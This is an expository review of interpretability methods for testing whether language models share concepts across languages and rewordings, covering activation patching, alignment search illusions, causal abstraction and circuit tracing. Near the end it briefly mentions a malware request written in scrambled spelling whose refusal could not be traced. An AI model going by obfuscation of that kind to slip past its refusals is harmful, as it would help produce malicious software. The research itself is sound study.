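$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $m$ is the probe's score, $a$ is the feature's activation, and the bracket is the difference between its activations in the two runs. If the score rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation and the activations differ by 2, the estimated effect is 0.6. Brinkmann and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over several points between the two activations.

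The comparison used the 32 most influential features for each probe. For the same concept in two languages, the two sets shared up to about 21 features, or about 50% of all the distinct features in both sets. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

They then switched off every feature that was influential in at least two languages, which reduced the probes' average performance in Llama to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. A small group of widely shared features therefore accounts for most of what the probes detect.

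This shows that the probes depend on shared features, but the model might not. The SAEs were trained mostly on English text, so they may have learned few features specific to other languages, which could raise the overlap.

Brinkmann and colleagues set a single shared feature to an unusually high or low value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They tried to change one grammatical property in its output, such as past tense to present or singular to plural. Changing one feature was often enough, and other grammatical properties usually stayed the same, but for some concepts it often wasn't enough.

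The successful cases show that the same feature can control a grammatical property in several languages. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the interventions often required feature values far outside their usual range, and the values had to be adjusted for each concept and language. Some interventions produced nonsense, and some features that strongly affected the probes had little effect on the translations.

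### Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

A feature can be active under two wordings and still affect the answer differently in each. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this kind of variation in Gemma-2-2B by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recording how the scores for all possible next tokens changed each time. They used the SAE's reconstruction both with and without the feature, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of the feature.

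Each context gives a list of score changes, which they treated as a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The average similarity between contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k,$$

where $n$ is the number of contexts. It equals 1 if removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction. If two of three contexts agree perfectly and the other is at right angles to both, it is 1/3. When there was no single direction, Hoang and colleagues checked for other patterns, such as effects that vary along only a few directions.

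The comparison covers two groups of features. One group helps the model recall which country a city is in. The other is active when the model follows a pattern set by the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier or applying an invented rule. The table combines the results from three SAEs and leaves out features with too few usable contexts. Some features in the second group count more than once because they were active in several tasks.

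| Effect of removing the feature | Features for countries | Features for patterns in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| A few directions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Opposite or clustered directions | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern that fits the categories | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Very few features in either group had one consistent effect, but the features did matter. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of words and the model had to give the right label. Removing nine features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

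A feature may play the same role in two prompts even if its effects on next-token scores differ. For example, a feature that helps with copying should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Likewise, removing a feature for smallness might lower the score of "big" in English and "grand" in French.

Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of one model and did not compare paraphrases or translations of the same prompt. Their method would fairly test whether a shared feature has the same effect in paraphrases with the same correct answer. For translations, a better test would be whether removing the feature lowers the probability of "big" in English and "grand" in French by similar amounts.

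## How an intervention can succeed without a shared concept

Copying part of a model's state from one prompt into another can change the answer even if the model doesn't represent the two words in the same way. Suppose a researcher copies part of the state from an English prompt about "hot" into a French question asking for the opposite of "petit", and the answer changes from "grand" to "froid". A shared representation would naturally explain the change, but if an automated search chose which part to copy, it may have found one that changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. With a flexible enough search, swaps can succeed even in a network with random weights.

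### Stating the hypothesis as an algorithm

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The researcher writes down an algorithm, pairs its variables with parts of the network, and swaps states between runs to check the pairing.

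Their example is a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $m = x + y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gives 6. If $m$ takes its value from (4, 5, 6) instead, it becomes 9 and the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. So if $L$ holds $m$, copying the state at $L$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should make the network output 12. If $L$ also supplied $z$, the output would be 15. For a target input $a$ and a source input $a'$, the test is

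$$C^{\,m \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{\,L \leftarrow a'}(a),$$

where $C$ is the algorithm's output after the change and $N$ is the network's. The hypothesis requires this to hold for every pair of inputs, and the location that holds $z$ has to pass a similar test.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If only two answers are possible, random guessing gives an IIA of 50%.

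For the question about opposites, the algorithm could have one variable for the concept and another for the language of the answer. "Both wordings set the same concept variable" then becomes a claim about swaps at one location:

| Source prompt | Target prompt | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| English, "hot" | English, "small" | "cold" |
| English, "hot" | French, "petit" | "froid" |
| French, "petit" | English, "hot" | "big" |
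| English, "small" | French, "petit" | "grand" (no change) |

A model with a separate concept of smallness for each language could pass the first test and fail the second and third.

A whole state usually carries more than the concept, so researchers often try to copy only part of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which several of the same researchers introduced in 2023, learns which part. In its simplest form, it looks for a single direction $v$ of length 1 and patches the state only along that direction:

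$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_T + (v \cdot h_S - v \cdot h_T)\,v.$$

Here $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the states from the source and target runs. Training adjusts $v$ until the patched output matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. This is a problem because training rewards any direction that produces the predicted output.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden units, $(x, 0, x)$, and then computes

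$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning it does not affect the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 for every input.

Now patch from $x = 3$ into $x = 1$ along the diagonal of the first two units, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$. The source state's projection on $v$ is $3/\sqrt{2}$ and the target's is $1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$. The patch therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$ to the target state:

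$$(1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3.$$

The output is 3, as if the patch had replaced the third unit, but the third unit hasn't changed. The first unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the second turned it into a change in the output. Patching either one alone would not have changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to. The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. To do this, it uses information about whether the repeated name, John, came first or second when the two were introduced. Earlier work had identified the attention heads that pass on this information and had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS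 to look for a direction that carried the information in that MLP's hidden units and, for comparison, for another in the residual stream after the same layer.

They measured the percentage of the correct name's lead over the wrong name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average after the patch. A negative value means the patch increased the correct name's lead.

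| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the rest of that direction | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, the learned direction removed almost half of the lead, while patching the whole MLP state slightly increased it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction creates an effect that the MLP doesn't normally have. They recommend three checks:

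- Patch only the part of the direction that later steps read. If most of the effect disappears, it depended on a disconnected part.
- Compare how much the prompts differ along the two parts. In the MLP, they differed much more along the part that the output ignores.
- Patch the whole component, to see whether it normally has any effect.

The residual-stream direction did much better. Most of its effect remained when Makelov and colleagues kept only the part that the relevant attention heads read. It was also close to the direction those heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of about 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything the model computes at a token passes through it. An MLP is only a side branch, so the model's usual route can bypass it.

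The illusion in the MLP appeared on test prompts with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so it doesn't come from memorised training examples. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The success of such a patch is therefore very weak evidence that the MLP represents the order of the names.

### Whether this is really an illusion

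In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the checks can also reject good explanations. They apply the first check to the copying network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part retains 20% of the effect, so the third unit also counts as an illusion under this check.

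The 20% figure depends on leaving the shortened part at its new length. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as the formula for a patch requires, it has the full effect and the third unit passes, but so does the diagonal direction. This network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the part of any other direction that affects the output lies along that same line. The check can't distinguish the good direction from the illusory one in this network under either convention. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output can depend on as many as 768 directions.

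Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the copying network's hidden units, without changing what the network computes, makes the diagonal direction the one that carries the signal. The network is so simple that neither the original description nor the rotated one is uniquely correct. They argue that real models are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden units with the residual stream.

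Wu and colleagues also question whether the GPT-2 patch succeeded at all. It changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, because they have found IIA of around 85% in other work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to an answer. Three components that each removed about half of the lead would be enough to change the answer.

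Wu and colleagues see nothing suspicious about a direction that includes a disconnected part. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and some of these may have no effect on the next layer. If learned directions do have such effects, they would call this evidence of "latent causal structure".

That may be a reasonable description if the goal is to learn what a network can be made to do. But a study of rewordings is meant to find out whether the model uses the same concept when it reads two ordinary sentences. A pathway that is inactive on both sentences can't be used to determine this.

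### Why part of a state can do more than the whole

In the table above, even the good direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that the excess comes mostly from how researchers train such directions. If so, the larger effect is not good evidence that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

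Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and target states, and let $w$ describe how strongly the answer responds to movement in each direction. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Patching the whole state has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$, where $w$ is how much the answer responds to a change in the state and $\Delta$ is how far the patch moves the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if the state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together shift the answer in the opposite direction.

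In their two-dimensional example, the source and target states differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and a patch's effect is the dot product of the change it makes with $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, as does patching along $\Delta$ alone. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it also moves the state by 0.35 along the second axis, where the source and target don't differ. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This second case is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. The first axis is disconnected, meaning it doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant, meaning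 it affects the output but doesn't differ between the two states.

DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it favours these halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. The learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. They then changed only the loss, so that it penalised any departure from the whole-state effect. Directions trained from the same starting points then had effects that differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3.0%.

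DAS also had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in six smaller models. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. These effects were mostly small. Much of the excess came from changes in attention, since a learned direction can make a later token attend to a position that would otherwise receive little attention.

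Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the whole-state effect at the same location:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state, either alone or in combination with one other part of the sentence.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence for the location.
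3. If copying the whole state has no positive effect, don't treat a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

The MLP direction in GPT-2 clearly fails this standard, with 46.7% against −8%. The residual-stream direction has a modest excess at a location that the model does use. But the comparison measures only effect size, so it misses the illusion in the copying network, where the diagonal direction and the whole state both change the output from 1 to 3. Researchers therefore also need to check the direction itself.

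Copying the whole state from an English prompt into a French one can also switch the answer to English, so the French answer "froid" may gain less than it would from copying the concept alone. A learned direction could therefore legitimately have a larger effect than the whole state, by changing the concept without changing the language. Tanyel and Ayvaz note a similar problem with the RAVEL benchmark, where copying the whole state is expected to fail because it also changes attributes that should stay the same. Using paraphrases in one language avoids this problem, as does patching at a token where the state doesn't yet determine the language of the answer.

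### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

DAS can only rotate the model's activations before choosing which part to swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that allowing more flexible maps, which some concepts might need, makes the test meaningless unless researchers add some other restriction.

An alignment map rewrites the activations of a layer as a new list of numbers, and it has to be reversible. The researcher swaps some of the new numbers between runs and then converts the result back into ordinary activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too, there are maps under which every swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

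- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to arrange the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The proof works because the activations still identify the input. A complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from them and store it in one of the new numbers. After a swap, the map converts the changed list into whichever activations produce the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

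Two different algorithms can give the same answers to the question about opposites in English and French. One has a single variable for smallness in both languages. The other has a separate variable for each language and looks up the answer separately in each. If a model answers every question correctly, the theorem guarantees that an unrestricted map can match it perfectly to either algorithm. A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence of which algorithm the model uses.

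The theorem shows only that such maps exist, but Sutter and colleagues also learned them in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for untrained Pythia models with random weights. It was also high for trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

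### Three ways to restrict the test

One response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a small network that they trained to compute a logical rule as "(A and B) or (B and C)" rather than as the equivalent "B and (A or C)". With linear maps, swaps in the second layer gave almost perfect IIA for the first algorithm and only about 75% for the second. With non-linear maps, both were nearly perfect. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm instead, linear maps again gave higher IIA for the algorithm the network had been trained to use.

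This supports using linear maps, but not in every case. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, so a single direction could miss part of a real concept. Linear maps can also be too permissive. The directions studied by Makelov and colleagues, and by Tanyel and Ayvaz, were all linear, yet some had effects the network doesn't normally produce.

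In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues connect this problem to the old "triviality arguments" in philosophy, according to which almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if any mapping is allowed. They warn that looser rules for mappings may lead researchers to find too many representations. A claim that a model has a concept therefore includes a choice of which mappings to allow.

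Another option is to weigh the accuracy of a map against its complexity. In Pythia-410M, a non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, including before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The model seems to develop a representation that simpler maps can use. But there is no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers working on probes faced the same problem and never solved it. Comparing trained and random models using the same type of map at least avoids having to make that decision.

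For rewordings, the most useful response is to test the map on new inputs. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-410M with separate sets of names. They could no longer find a map that worked for the random model, while the trained model still had perfect IIA with a non-linear map and reasonably high IIA with a linear one. The map for the random model had probably worked earlier because it had learned particular names.

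This covers only one task and one model size, and new inputs don't expose every false success. The illusion in GPT-2 persisted when the names and templates changed, because the same dormant pathway is available for any sentence of that type. The excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured also usually remained on new examples. It often disappeared when the test prompts differed from the training prompts in construction or template, which is a reason to vary those as well as the individual words.

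### Fitting on one wording and testing on another

A study of rewordings could easily go wrong by training a direction on the same swaps it is meant to explain. Suppose a model uses unrelated codes for English and French, with no shared concept. In English prompts, the first number in its state is +1 for "hot" and −1 for "small", and the second number is 0. In French prompts, the first number is 0, and the second is +1 for "chaud" (hot) and −1 for "petit" (small). The English answer depends only on the sign of the first number, and the French answer only on the sign of the second.

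The English prompt about "hot" has the state (1, 0), and the French prompt about "petit" has (0, −1). Patching from English into French along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives

$$(0, -1) + 1.4 \times (0.6,\, 0.8) = (0.84,\, 0.12).$$

The 1.4 is the difference between the two states' projections on this direction, 0.6 and −0.8. The second number is now positive, so the answer changes from "grand" to "froid". Patching along this direction from English into French also gives the right answer for every other combination of these words, so IIA would be 100% even without a shared concept.

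Two further tests would reveal the problem. One is to patch from French into English. Copying from "chaud" into the English prompt about "small" changes the first number from −1 to only −0.16, so the answer remains "big". The other is to train the direction only on swaps between English prompts. This would produce the direction (1, 0), which has no effect on the French answer.

A patching study should therefore fit a direction on one set of wordings and test it, unchanged, on wordings not used in the fitting. For the question about opposites, the researcher could fit the direction on English prompts with several templates, then test it first on new English words, then on new templates, and finally on French. The French test should also use new concepts. If "hot" and "small" appear in the fitting prompts, the direction might work only for those two concepts, so success with "chaud" and "petit"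 would be weak evidence that it works for other words.

Each test needs a benchmark for a good score, such as a direction trained on French for the French prompts. If the French direction succeeds where the English one fails, the English direction may have picked up something specific to English, or the model may encode the concept differently in each language. Training on several languages and testing on one that was left out would help separate these explanations, because a direction that relies on features peculiar to one language would do worse in training.

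The researcher should also run the whole procedure on a random model, compare the learned effect with the whole-state effect, and check how much of the learned effect remains after removing the part that later steps ignore. The researcher should also test swaps that shouldn't change the answer. For example, after copying from "small" into the question about "petit", the answer should still be "grand". Every successful swap into a French prompt should still produce a French word.

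## Tracing the computation behind one question asked in three languages

Patching can show that a state from an English prompt also works in a French one, but not which later steps use that state. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to identify those steps and compare them across languages. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion study applies it to the question about the opposite of "small".

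### Replacing the MLPs with features

A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's state at one layer, but it doesn't describe how the model gets from one state to the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead imitates the MLPs' part of the computation. It has a set of features for each layer, and each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right).$$

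Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ contains the features' input directions, and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ contains their activations. The features then predict the output of the MLP in their own layer and in every later one:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

For example, the prediction for layer 3 is the sum of contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3. Training minimises the squared difference between the predictions and the MLPs' real outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

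Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, so letting features write to later layers makes the circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that work on one layer at a time produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needed only features in layer 1.

Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Substituting a CLT for the model's MLPs produces a replacement model, which runs on features instead of neurons. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so its answers often differ from the original model's.

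### Drawing the graph for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, researchers first correct the replacement model. At every token and layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer. The corrected model then matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

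Freezing these parts makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The total input to a feature is then a sum of separate contributions, and the contribution from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a "virtual weight" that combines all the direct routes between the two:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell})^{\top} J^{\ell}\,\mathbf{e}_t.$$

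In this formula, $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the vector the source feature writes to layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the target's input direction. The matrix $J^{\ell}$ describes how the frozen attention and rescaling carry a change from the source's token at layer $\ell$ to the target's token and layer.

Suppose a smallness feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a largeness feature, so it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If another feature contributes 0.8 and the error terms contribute −0.3, the total input is 2.5, and the largeness feature is active if its threshold is below 2.5.

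An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to remove the unimportant ones. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

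$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

The first term covers direct effects, the second covers two-step paths, and each later term covers paths one step longer. If smallness supplies 40% of the input to largeness, and largeness supplies 50% of the input to the answer, that path contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, which is roughly a tenth of all nodes.

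A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". In one example, the model has to give the acronym of a fictional organisation with "Digital" in its name. Three features respond to that word in different contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word's first letter, so the researchers put all three in one group. The researchers then suppress or activate such groups in the original model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

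### The opposite of "small" in three graphs

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs for the English, French and Chinese questions have the same overall structure. Features at the word for "small" represent size. At the final token, early features detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark, and antonym features become active in the middle layers. Other features promote the idea of "large", and language-specific ones help turn it into the English, French or Chinese word.

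The earlier count of 20 out of 27 features active on all three prompts covers only groups that the researchers had already classed as multilingual. It supports the claim that most features in these groups respond in all three languages, but it does not measure how much of the whole computation the languages share.

The count of 10 features that appeared in all three pruned graphs comes closer to measuring shared use, but a fixed cutoff can exaggerate differences. A feature just above the cutoff in English and just below it in French would be missing from the French graph, even if it had almost the same effect in both. Different features in a group can also have the same function. Changing the features and seeing how the answer changes is therefore a better test than counting them.

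### Changing one part of the question at a time

Lindsey and colleagues split the question into three parts: an operation (finding the antonym), the word it applies to, and the language. They swapped the features for each part separately.

| Swap | Where the features are | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Middle layers, at the final token | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
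| Small to hot | Early layers, at the word for "small" | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| One language to another | First few layers, at the final token | The same answer in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. If Claude had unrelated codes for each language, English features for heat would be unlikely to make it give the French word for "cold". The researchers also didn't have to fit a new direction for each language, so the swaps avoid the main weakness of a patch trained on the same language pair it is meant to explain. Putting features from the French prompt into the English one would be a useful further test.

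The language swap changed the language of the answer but left the operation and the word unchanged, so Claude can handle these parts of the question at least partly independently. Other concepts may not separate from language as neatly as size does.

The synonym swap also reduced the activity of the features for "large" and left earlier features unchanged, as one would expect if the antonym features come between the two. However, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their activation on the English synonym prompt. The swap started to work at about four times the activation on that prompt, a threshold that was fairly similar in all three languages.

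That similarity suggests that the features have comparable effects in English, French and Chinese. The high intervention strength makes it less certain that Claude normally uses them in this way. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly strong interventions, and suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger intervention has to compensate for the missing part. A strong intervention could also change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as some learned patches do.

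### English as the default

The features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French and Chinese equivalents. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote a specific word in one language.

English also has a less direct advantage. Some features make the word "large" less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. The features that respond to an English quotation mark help the English answer mainly by suppressing these features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude's representation is genuinely multilingual, with English as the default for output.

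This concerns how Claude turns a concept into a word, so it is compatible with a shared concept. It also fits Körner and colleagues' finding that the shared state doesn't appear to be simply the English one, since English can be the easiest language for the model to produce even if the model doesn't represent everything in English.

### How closely the graphs match the model

Most accuracy measurements come from the 18-layer test model rather than Claude. Without error terms or frozen attention, the replacement model built from the test model's largest CLT chose the same next token as the test model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the test model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier text is probably higher. Claude's figure could be lower, since its largest CLT had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5%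 for the test model's.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on the unexplained error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score also counts partial explanations, by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens. The scores are 0.61 and 0.80 in an example that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, in which the model predicts "telephone" after "Examiner interviews are available via".

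The two scores are compatible because losses compound along a path. If every node received 80% of its input from features or tokens, only 64% of the influence would remain traceable after two steps back. In the example, about 39% of the influence on the answer starts at an error term. With single-layer transcoders, the completeness score was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

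Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of switching a feature off. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on other features was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects are large. However, the test compared only the size of the effects, not whether they were positive or negative.

Part of this success may be nearly automatic. While attention stays frozen, the weights that determine an arrow in the graph also determine the direct effect of changing its source. Suppose that in the graph, smallness excites largeness, and largeness promotes "big". Suppressing smallness will almost certainly weaken largeness in the experiment, so the informative result is whether "big" also becomes less likely.

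The corrected replacement model predicts the effects of a change less accurately as they pass through more layers. One layer after a change, the effects in the replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers, especially in the size of the effects. The route from "small" to the answer crosses many layers, so the swaps that changed Claude's answers are stronger evidence than the chain of features in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the answer as their most important check.

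A CLT can misrepresent how the model works even if it predicts every MLP output correctly. For example, a model might represent "small" in layer 2 and use it to compute "large" in layer 8. The CLT could instead produce both results with a single layer-2 feature, which may incur a smaller training penalty than two separate features. The graph would then omit the step in layer 8. If English and French used different intermediate steps, these shortcuts could make their graphs look more alike than the computations are.

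The three-language case is also one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to report. They gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts. The case therefore can't show how often Claude shares a computation between languages.

### What the graphs leave out

Attention selects which earlier tokens to use and copies information from them. Attribution graphs include the copying but treat the selection as fixed. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to this prediction, but doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt".

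The same gap affects the most important step in the antonym question, the change from "small" to "large". Claude's antonym features seem to cause this change by altering where attention goes, which the graph can't explain. Explaining it could show whether Claude has a general method for finding opposites or has memorised a pair of words in each language. The synonym swap shows that the antonym features affect the outcome in all three languages, but not that attention does the same thing each time. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) presents a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add them to the graphs. Applying this method to all three versions of the question could fill the gap.

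Error terms can hide much more than one step. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. A question in a rare language or an unusual script could have the same problem. Its graph might share few features with the English one because the CLT describes the text poorly, even if the model processes both questions the same way.

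Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, although their inactivity can affect the output. For instance, Claude has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. A graph for a question about that name would normally omit those features. Similarly, if an English quotation mark suppressed a feature that promotes French words, the English graph would omit that feature. Comparing graphs for matched prompts can reveal such features, because a feature that is inactive in one language may be active in another.

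Grouping features by hand adds more uncertainty. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed. Two graphs can each have a box labelled "large" that contains different features, and the simplified diagrams would then look identical. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results, but choosing a group in advance doesn't make it a single unit inside the model.

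One small experiment shows how much the grouping of features can matter. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features were also more specialised in larger CLTs. The model may have no general representation of "about to say *during*", or the CLT may have split one across several features. For the same reason, the count of 10 shared features out of 27 could overstate or understate how much of the computation English, French and Chinese share.

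### Tracing a mechanism that was already known

A good way to test a tracing method is to use it on a computation that researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) does this with GPT-2 and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 11. Earlier research had identified the parts of GPT-2 that produce such continuations and found that the model also uses them for related tasks.

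Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and two other organisations summarise the results in a joint 2025 report. The CLT found relevant features without special adjustment. One was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it suppressed smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task.

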